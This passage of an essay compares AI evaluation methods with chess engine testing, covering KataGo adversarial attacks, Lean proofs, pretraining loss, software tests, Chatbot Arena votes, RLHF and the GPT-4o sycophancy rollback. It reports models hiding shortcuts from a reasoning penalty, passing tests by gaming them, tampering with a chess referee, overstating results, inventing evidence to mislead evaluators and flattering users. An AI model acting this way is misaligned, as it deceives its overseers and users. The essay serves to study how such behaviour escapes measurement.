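An adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers started with older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary's results improved. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal values.

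The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It reached positions where KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost on points. It won 99.9% of these games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a new adversary.

The new adversary found a different weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how it builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and loses all of the ring's stones at once. The adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move and played well above human strength. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training the adversary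 took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

No single rating can describe the adversary that beat KataGo. By the Elo formula, its 1,007 wins out of 1,052 would put it about 540 points above KataGo, yet amateurs beat it because it plays Go poorly apart from the one trick that works against KataGo.

KataGo's high rating was a fair summary of its games against the opponents in its pool, but none of them played the way the adversary did. Adding more Go programs to the pool might not have helped, since the same adversary also beat several others without further training. Those programs had learned Go in much the same way as KataGo and shared its weakness. Human experts also learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

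### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research on the attack. Such rings are rare in self-play, so training gives the network too few examples to learn how to handle them. They also come in a huge number of variants, which differ in features such as the size of the ring and the state of the group inside it, and an adversary needs to find only one that works.

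The developer started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions that already contained such rings. *Go has been un-solved* reports that after two months in which these games made up a few tenths of a percent of the training games, KataGo's predictions had changed dramatically in many of the positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when they trained the adversary further, it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board* reports that it won 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

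They also found an unrelated weakness. Another adversary won 91% of its games against the same version, at 512 positions per move, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. A rule against repeating an earlier position prevented KataGo from capturing a stone in return. The developer said that this rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions, and that the network's predictions in the positions used by the attack did not change when he changed the rule. He had already added examples of both attacks to the training games in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games even at 65,536 positions per move.

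For their second defence, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo won most games against every earlier adversary, but the final adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They then trained a new adversary, which had not taken part in the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made attacks harder.

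The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore fail to detect that a long ring is in danger. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached professional strength, but an adversary beat it in 78% of games. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at a lower search setting. This makes self-play training a more likely cause than the convolutional network, though a deeper transformer might do better.

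Defending against any one known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest faster ways of finding attacks, so that developers can train the program against many more. They also suggest training methods that use a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while opponents attack it.

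Stockfish may be less vulnerable than KataGo. It regularly plays against engines that work quite differently, such as Leela, and it searches far more positions. But Fishtest would be unlikely to reveal this kind of weakness, because it tests each patch against a nearly identical engine, which would share the weakness and be unlikely to steer the game towards it.

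## Which other AI systems have a result to be judged by

Even with these blind spots, game results are a better test than the developers of most other AI systems have. A chess result is trustworthy because the rules are independent of the players, winning is the goal itself, results come quickly and cheaply, an equal opponent keeps the test hard, test games resemble real use, and a lost game does no harm. Few other tasks meet all six conditions. The table starts with the tasks where developers can most easily use results to choose between two versions of a system.

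| Task | Judge outside the system | Result is the goal | Fast and cheap | Stays hard | Like real use | Failure harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | yes | partly | mostly | yes | yes | yes |
| Predicting text | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Software with tests | partly | partly | yes | no | partly | yes |
| AI research | partly | yes | no | yes | partly | yes |
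| Forecasting | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Medical treatment | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Forecasting meets five of the six conditions but ranks near the bottom, because a developer who has to wait a year for each result can't test thousands of patches.

### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we first define an even number as one that equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. We then take two even numbers, 2*k* and 2*m*, and show that their sum is 2(*k* + *m*), which fits the definition. Lean's checking program, the kernel, verifies that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it. If any step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, whether a professor or an AI system wrote it.

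A computer-checked proof is the closest match to checkmate. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, was ready the next day, so people could know the proof was correct without being able to find it or even follow it. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn around, in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

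Without a formal check, people have to read the proof. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had run a model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness in such cases is "hard to establish without expert review". Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games in 2016. By contrast, when OpenAI sent round a proof of the stronger version, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed it was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version, and that he expected to need some time to digest it.

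The kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A conjecture that involves subtraction could therefore be true in Lean for a reason unrelated to the original problem.

Automatic proof checking matters when results arrive faster than people can read them. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof, but that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

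A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which rules out any space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report shows that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many exist, which that proof does not cover.

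The kernel also does not measure whether a theorem was worth proving. A model could produce a million correct theorems about the sums of particular pairs of numbers. OpenAI avoided this by giving its model about 4,000 major open problems that people had chosen, and the model solved or partly solved 9% of them. The choice of problems also kept the test hard. But mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

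Using proofs to compare versions of a model, as Fishtest uses games to compare versions of a chess engine, could be expensive. Suppose two versions each attempted all 4,000 problems and solved about 9% of them. The difference between their success rates would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, or less if both versions tend to solve the same problems, much as game pairs cancel the luck of the opening. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much, one comparison would cost between $800,000 and $8 million. Solved problems also can't be reliably reused, because later models may learn the published proofs in training. Easier problems are cheaper and more plentiful, but a strong model solves nearly all of them, so they no longer distinguish one version from the next.

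### Predicting text

Before a language model learns to answer questions or write programs, developers train it to predict text, a stage they call pretraining. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is an average over all the tokens that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave the actual token)

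If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3 = 0.77. A model that is certain of every token and always right would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

This measure is much like a chess result, because the text determines the right answer and no judge has to predict better than the model. One measurement takes little computing and works at any level of ability, as long as the model has not seen the text before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using it to compare models from different companies. He argued that most AI methods use the intelligence of a trained text predictor, so better prediction drives most other progress.

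overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave the actual token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. That looks like a modest change for such a large difference in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

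Loss therefore precisely measures something developers want only as a means to a useful model, and usefulness can change while loss stays the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward successful attempts. Don't Worry About the Vase similarly notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says one difficulty with basing a limit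 on it is that it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress the loss leaves out. Vladimir Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models whose weights are public, and compared it with their scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. He fitted the formula

index score = constant − *b* × loss + 6.9 × years since a fixed date

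The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. But its last term means that if two models have equal loss, the one released a year later should score 6.9 points higher. The best models of this kind gained 13.3 points a year, so scores at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast as the best scores, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doesn't know how well the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

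Loss can also mislead when somebody has a reason to change it. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears, however capable it is. A company that had agreed to a limit on loss might find subtler ways to make a strong model look weak. Developers could also make a chess engine lose deliberately, but they have no reason to do so when testing patches.

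Even an honest measurement can be hard to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argued that the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Two broader measures of capability show no such change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which the loss doesn't capture. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher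 Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of text. Even if the loss did fall faster, that doesn't show how much the models' abilities improved, whereas a chess engine's game results measure its improvement directly.

### Software and its tests

Programmers have long checked their code with tests, which run part of a program on a chosen input and compare the output with the right answer. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark for AI programmers, uses such tests. It gives a model a problem reported in an open-source project, has it change the code, and runs a set of tests on the result. This is fast and cheap, and the score doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own code.

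But people wrote the tests, which can accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The software company Tessl quotes OpenAI's explanation that because the projects are public and widely discussed, developers have difficulty keeping them out of the training data.

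Together, the two faults mean that a higher score near the top of the scale can be a sign of a worse measurement. Suppose the tests reject correct solutions to 10% of the problems. A perfect programmer who had never seen the benchmark would score 90%. A model that scores 95% must have matched the tests in some other way, perhaps by remembering the published solutions. Testing a chess engine against its predecessor has no such ceiling.

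Bad code can also pass tests, which try only a few inputs and don't check whether other people can read and maintain the code. In March 2026 METR reported how often a project's maintainers would accept changes that passed the tests. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to the blog Entropic Thoughts, the horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8 when METR counted only changes that maintainers would merge. The blog also reports no improvement in merge rates since early 2025, though METR saw a slight rise. The models compared are now old, so neither the 8 minutes nor the flat trend describes current ones, but the sixfold difference still shows how much a test score can differ from a measure of what maintainers would accept.

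Tests become less reliable when developers train a model to pass them. For example, if the tests check whether a function returns 7 for the input 3 and 12 for the input 8, a model can pass by writing a function that only stores those two answers. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 changes, of which 50 really fix a bug, and the tests pass all 50 along with 2% of the others. Then 19 bad changes pass, making up 28% of all those that pass. If training the model to pass the tests raises that 2% to 10%, 95 bad changes pass and make up 66%. Running the tests again doesn't help, because the results are the same each time. In chess, a worthless patch that has passed by luck will usually fail when the developers play new games.

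Penalizing a model for taking shortcuts can teach it to hide them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts it admitted would have made the penalty look effective.

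Language models told to beat a chess engine have sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it, because they had access to the referee. On Fishtest, a separate program keeps track of the board and accepts only moves and scores from the engines. Software developers can get closer to this setup by hiding some tests from the model and running them on a machine it can't change. This protects the tests from tampering but doesn't make them more complete.

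### AI research

AI research looks easy to judge, because researchers can test a new training method by training one model with it and one without, then comparing the two. In a public contest that has run since 2024, people try to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. As on Fishtest, each accepted idea becomes part of the version that the next idea has to beat.

The contest is weak evidence about how well AI systems do research. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* summarises several reasons. An AI system may be repeating an idea from its training data. The public record lists only the ideas that worked, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The contest also uses a model with 124 million parameters, and an idea that helps at that size may not help in the largest models.

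Results from fast games may not hold in slower ones, but Stockfish's developers can repeat a test at slower speeds using a few years of processor time, which volunteers provide. An AI company can afford very few full-scale training runs, so it must choose most ideas using small experiments and extrapolate. With only one full-scale run, it is hard to rule out luck as the cause of a difference that luck would produce in one run out of five.

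In October 2026 Epoch AI tested directly whether models can invent a training method. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and compared their best methods with a recent human one that they had not seen. The score was

share of the human gain = improvement from the model's method / improvement from the human method

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which Epoch AI could tell because it had measured the improvement itself. Judging the models by their write-ups would have been like judging a chess engine by whether its moves look better, with the added problem that the models wrote the reports themselves.

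Two newer models did better but did not match the human method, even though it was in their training data. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of their ability to invent. A test like this works only until the method enters the training data, so its designers need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries. The results show that both models fell well short on this task, but a test based on a single method can't establish that one model is seven times as good a researcher as the other.

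METR has a related difficulty with its tests. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". When tasks become too easy, no equal opponent is automatically available to replace them, so somebody has to design harder ones, find out how long they take people, and check the results.

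### Forecasts and other late results

An event either happens or it doesn't, so forecasters have a ground-truth outcome that no model can tamper with from inside a test. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average score is

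*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, so a forecaster does best by giving an honest estimate.

The luck makes small improvements hard to detect, just as in chess. Suppose the events all have a true probability of 50%. One model always forecasts 50%, and the other is off by *d*. The second model's score is worse by *d*² on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of *d*. For the 95% margin of error to be as small as the difference, we need 3.84/*d*² questions:

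| Error of the weaker model | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 96 |
| 10 percentage points | 380 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,500 |
| 2 percentage points | 9,600 |

These numbers are smaller than Fishtest's, but they assume that the questions are independent. A thousand questions about one election or war may contain little more information than a few dozen unrelated ones. Developers also have to wait for the events to happen before they can judge a patch. If the events are a year away, they can accept or reject only one patch a year, and by then the model is out of date.

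Developers can test forecasts without waiting for outcomes by asking the model about events that happened after its training data ends. They then have to make sure that no later information has leaked in, for instance through a search tool. This also works only for forecasts no longer than the time since the training data ended, so a model whose data ends six months ago can't be tested this way on events two years ahead. Consistency checks find some errors before the outcome is known.

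In medicine, a late result may also go unnoticed. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines a model that detects cancer on scans where no doctor can see it. If the model is scored against doctors' labels, each such detection counts as a false alarm, and its score falls because it has become better than the doctors. A year later, doctors can see the cancer in some of those patients, but the score changes only if somebody goes back to check.

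Treatment recommendations are harder still to judge, as Manheim also points out. If a model recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will refuse to give it, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked. Doctors can't test a strange idea on patients the way Stockfish's developers can let one lose 10,000 games, and even a careful trial takes years and tests one treatment.

### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

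Much valuable work has no proof checker or scoreboard. Developers can still improve a model at such work indirectly if learning to prove theorems and fix bugs also makes it better at running a business or designing a study. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are doubtful. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. An obvious explanation would be that developers can run reinforcement learning on millions of tasks that a computer can grade, but have no such supply of trustworthy rewards for open-ended tasks.

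Some measurements fit this view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on research work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the task length implied by the benchmarks was 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google measured. Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026. Part of the gap may come from his method, which converts scores on Epoch AI's index into task lengths on METR's scale. An error in that conversion would affect every comparison, though it would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33.

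Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a smaller piece of evidence. Three of its four measures of progress sped up around the time that developers started to use much more reinforcement learning. The exception came from a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that training had not focused on this setup. If that is right, the skill carried over imperfectly even between two kinds of programming that a computer can grade. Similarly, Stockfish 19 is far stronger at chess than Stockfish 11 but finds fewer long forced mates.

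The case for carry-over starts from Pachocki's argument that if most abilities draw on one underlying skill at prediction, improving that skill should help everywhere, including on tasks that nobody can grade. Ivanov's result partly supports this, since loss and release date alone predict most of the variation in a broad index of benchmarks. But a benchmark needs answers that somebody can score, so a strong correlation among benchmarks doesn't show how well the skill carries over to tasks that nobody can grade.

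That requires tests on open-ended work. Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Developers could not have used a proof checker to train for most of this work, so the rise is the best evidence that ability gained on other tasks carries over, although developers may also have trained on similar projects.

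These findings can be reconciled. Suppose success on checkable tasks rises from 50% to 90%, and on open-ended tasks from 5% to 40%. The gap grows from 45 percentage points to 50, but the success rate on checkable tasks goes from ten times the rate on open-ended tasks to little more than twice. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could call that a growing chasm, while their critics could call it rapid catching up. Either way, a developer can't infer progress on open-ended work from scores on checkable tasks, so it has to be measured separately. The freelance index does this by having people compare the finished projects, so its results are only as reliable as their judgement.

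## When human approval stands in for a result

People also judge most comparisons between chatbots. If someone asks for a tactful letter to a landlord, no rule determines which of two drafts is better, so developers ask people which one they prefer. Developers can then calculate ratings from these preferences as if they were game results.

### Votes in place of games

On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, a visitor types a question and gets answers from two anonymous language models. The visitor votes for one of the answers, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site turns these votes into a ranking. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, voters should prefer the first with probability

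1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

This is the Elo formula in different units. Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them into Elo points. The site originally reported Elo scores but switched to this method because it gives better statistical estimates. The ratings are calculated in nearly the same way as chess ratings and also depend on the pool of opponents, but a voter decides each result instead of the rules of chess.

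Chiang and colleagues checked the voters' judgment by having graduate students judge a sample of the same contests. The students spent three to five minutes on each and looked up the facts. The voters agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, while the students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

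If such mistakes are random, they do little harm, because they make the gap between the models look smaller than it is but still leave the better model ahead. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of its contests with the much weaker Llama-2-13B according to the voters, and 89.4% according to one student. If voters picked the wrong answer by accident one time in ten, 89.4% would fall to 81.5%, close to the voters' figure.

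Comparing two answers also works better than grading one, because people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change in 2024.

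Across the whole site, the average model of August 2024 would have scored about 78% against the average model of May 2023, a lead of 220 Elo. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6% over the same period, so the rate of dissatisfaction alone would have shown no progress.

### What more votes cannot fix

Suppose voters prefer the worse of two models 55% of the time, perhaps because its answers sound more confident.

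| Votes | Share for the worse model, with 95% margin | Chance that the worse model wins the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% ± 10 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 55% ± 3 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 55% ± 1 | over 99.99% |

The better model may still come out ahead by luck with 100 votes, but it has practically no chance with 10,000. The leaderboard then shows the worse model 35 Elo ahead, with a margin of error of 7. A sequential test would give the same wrong result, because it limits the risk of misjudging which model voters prefer, and here they prefer the worse one.

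Voters seem to share a bias of this kind about citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web and cite their sources. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations went with more votes almost as strongly as supporting ones did, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in their version of the formula above. On their scale, one extra unit of supporting citations would turn an even contest into a 57.1% win rate, compared with 56.8% for irrelevant citations. This is only a correlation, so other features of the answers may explain part of it. But if voters do give credit for citations without opening them, collecting more votes would measure that bias more precisely without removing it.

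### Training a model on approval

A biased vote does more damage when developers also use it for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This training strengthens any trait of the answers that raises those ratings, whether or not it makes the answers more correct.

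*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

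After training, evaluators approved of the output more often, but it was hardly more often correct. They accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
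| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A model's approval rate can rise even when its accuracy does not. Suppose a model is right half the time, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 47% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 63.5%. If the model is still right half the time but people accept 70% of its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to 75%.

On the questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the trained version's inventions, such as false statistics, more convincing. Its arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent. In the second row of the table, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance.

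For the programs, Wen and colleagues designed the reward to imitate human checking. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, its wrong programs could pass all the tests evaluators wrote themselves, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing. They spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes judging them.

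The researchers also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. These models gave more right answers and misled people far less often, so the flawed signal probably caused the problem, not the training method itself.

These models were small and are long outdated, so the percentages are poor evidence about current systems. Evaluators would presumably also have caught more errors if they had had an hour for each answer. But seven months later, something similar happened in a widely used product.

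### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it started to restore the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. In January 2020, Stockfish's developers faced a similar possibility that patches which had passed separately made the engine weaker when combined.

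OpenAI tested the combined version. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. No evaluation measured flattery specifically, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

A Stockfish developer in the same position would have been right to trust the numbers. As Romstad observed, experts often like changes that weaken an engine, and thousands of games can prove them wrong. But OpenAI's user test counted opinions. If people enjoy flattery, a larger test will show that more clearly. There were fewer expert testers, but they were asking whether the model behaved as it should, which the users' ratings did not measure.

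Users also gave their ratings too early. OpenAI wrote in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user can rate an answer within seconds, but if the answer encourages him to quit his job, he may not regret it until months later.

The case shows that a favourable user test can lead a major developer to release a model that it withdraws within days. OpenAI published no figures from the test, so readers cannot tell how strongly users preferred the flattering version. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the user tests look good.

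### Entering many versions and publishing one

Developers can also gain from voters' tastes without any training, by entering many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were doing this on Chatbot Arena. The site let them test unreleased versions under false names, and the scores of versions they did not release stayed private. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

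To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena, which operates the site, correctly notes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only the higher score still gains an advantage from that noise.

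The two sides disagree about the size of this advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions, and put the gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. Simple arithmetic supports the operators as far as luck is concerned. With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation of a score near 50% is

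0.5 / √3,000 = 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 Elo

The luckiest of 50 identical versions will on average score about 2.25 standard deviations too high, or 14 Elo. Ties would bring this down a little.

LMArena also argues that the luck soon disappears, because the released version keeps collecting new votes. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Stockfish's developers similarly use new games to remove selection bias.

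However, new votes can't remove a real difference in how much people like the versions. If one of the 27 writes longer answers with more citations, and voters like that, it will keep its lead. When LMArena says that the site benefits everyone by helping companies find their best models, it assumes that the version voters like best is the best one. Willison criticised an earlier reply from the operators for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of versions and quietly drop the losers.

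Companies can also train on the questions and votes they collect from LMArena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. LMArena replied that a language model judges that benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the model would have gained as much with human voters. The pattern still resembles a chess engine adapting to one opening book.

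Fishtest keeps a public page for every test, including the failures, and its developers allow only four or five tries at an idea. Singh and colleagues recommended similar rules for Chatbot Arena, which would publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

### Measuring against a professional

Evaluators can ask whether an AI system matches a human professional, instead of which of two AI systems is better. The Remote Labor Index does this with 240 freelance projects that Mazeika and colleagues collected, including architectural designs, animations and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

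The best score could rise from 2.5% to Anthropic's 41.3% in thirteen months because the early systems were far below the professionals. But a system that only matched the professional on every project would score 100%, the same as one that was far better. Evaluators can note that work exceeds the professional's, but it earns the same score as equal work.

Manheim gives an example of a similar ceiling where the outcome is objective. He says AI-driven cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers, but because they keep to the speed limit, nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

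Mazeika and colleagues use a second measure that has no such ceiling. Evaluators compare the work of two AI systems, and the results become Elo ratings on a scale where the human professionals are set at 1,000. The best agent of October 2025 was rated 509, and a future one could pass 1,000. But people still have to decide which work is better, and they often disagree. When evaluators could choose either system or a tie, two of them gave the same answer only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They rarely chose opposite winners, so most of the disagreement was over what counted as a tie.

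Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on the simpler question of whether the AI's work was acceptable. This is not very reassuring, because almost everything failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. If they each accepted 41.3% at random, they would agree only 51.5% of the time, so agreement on today's systems would be a much better test of the evaluators. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

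### Advice that experts would reject

Expert judges may even count superior ability as error. Manheim's argument for this has four steps:

1. In many fields, people measure AI systems by comparing their answers with those of experts.
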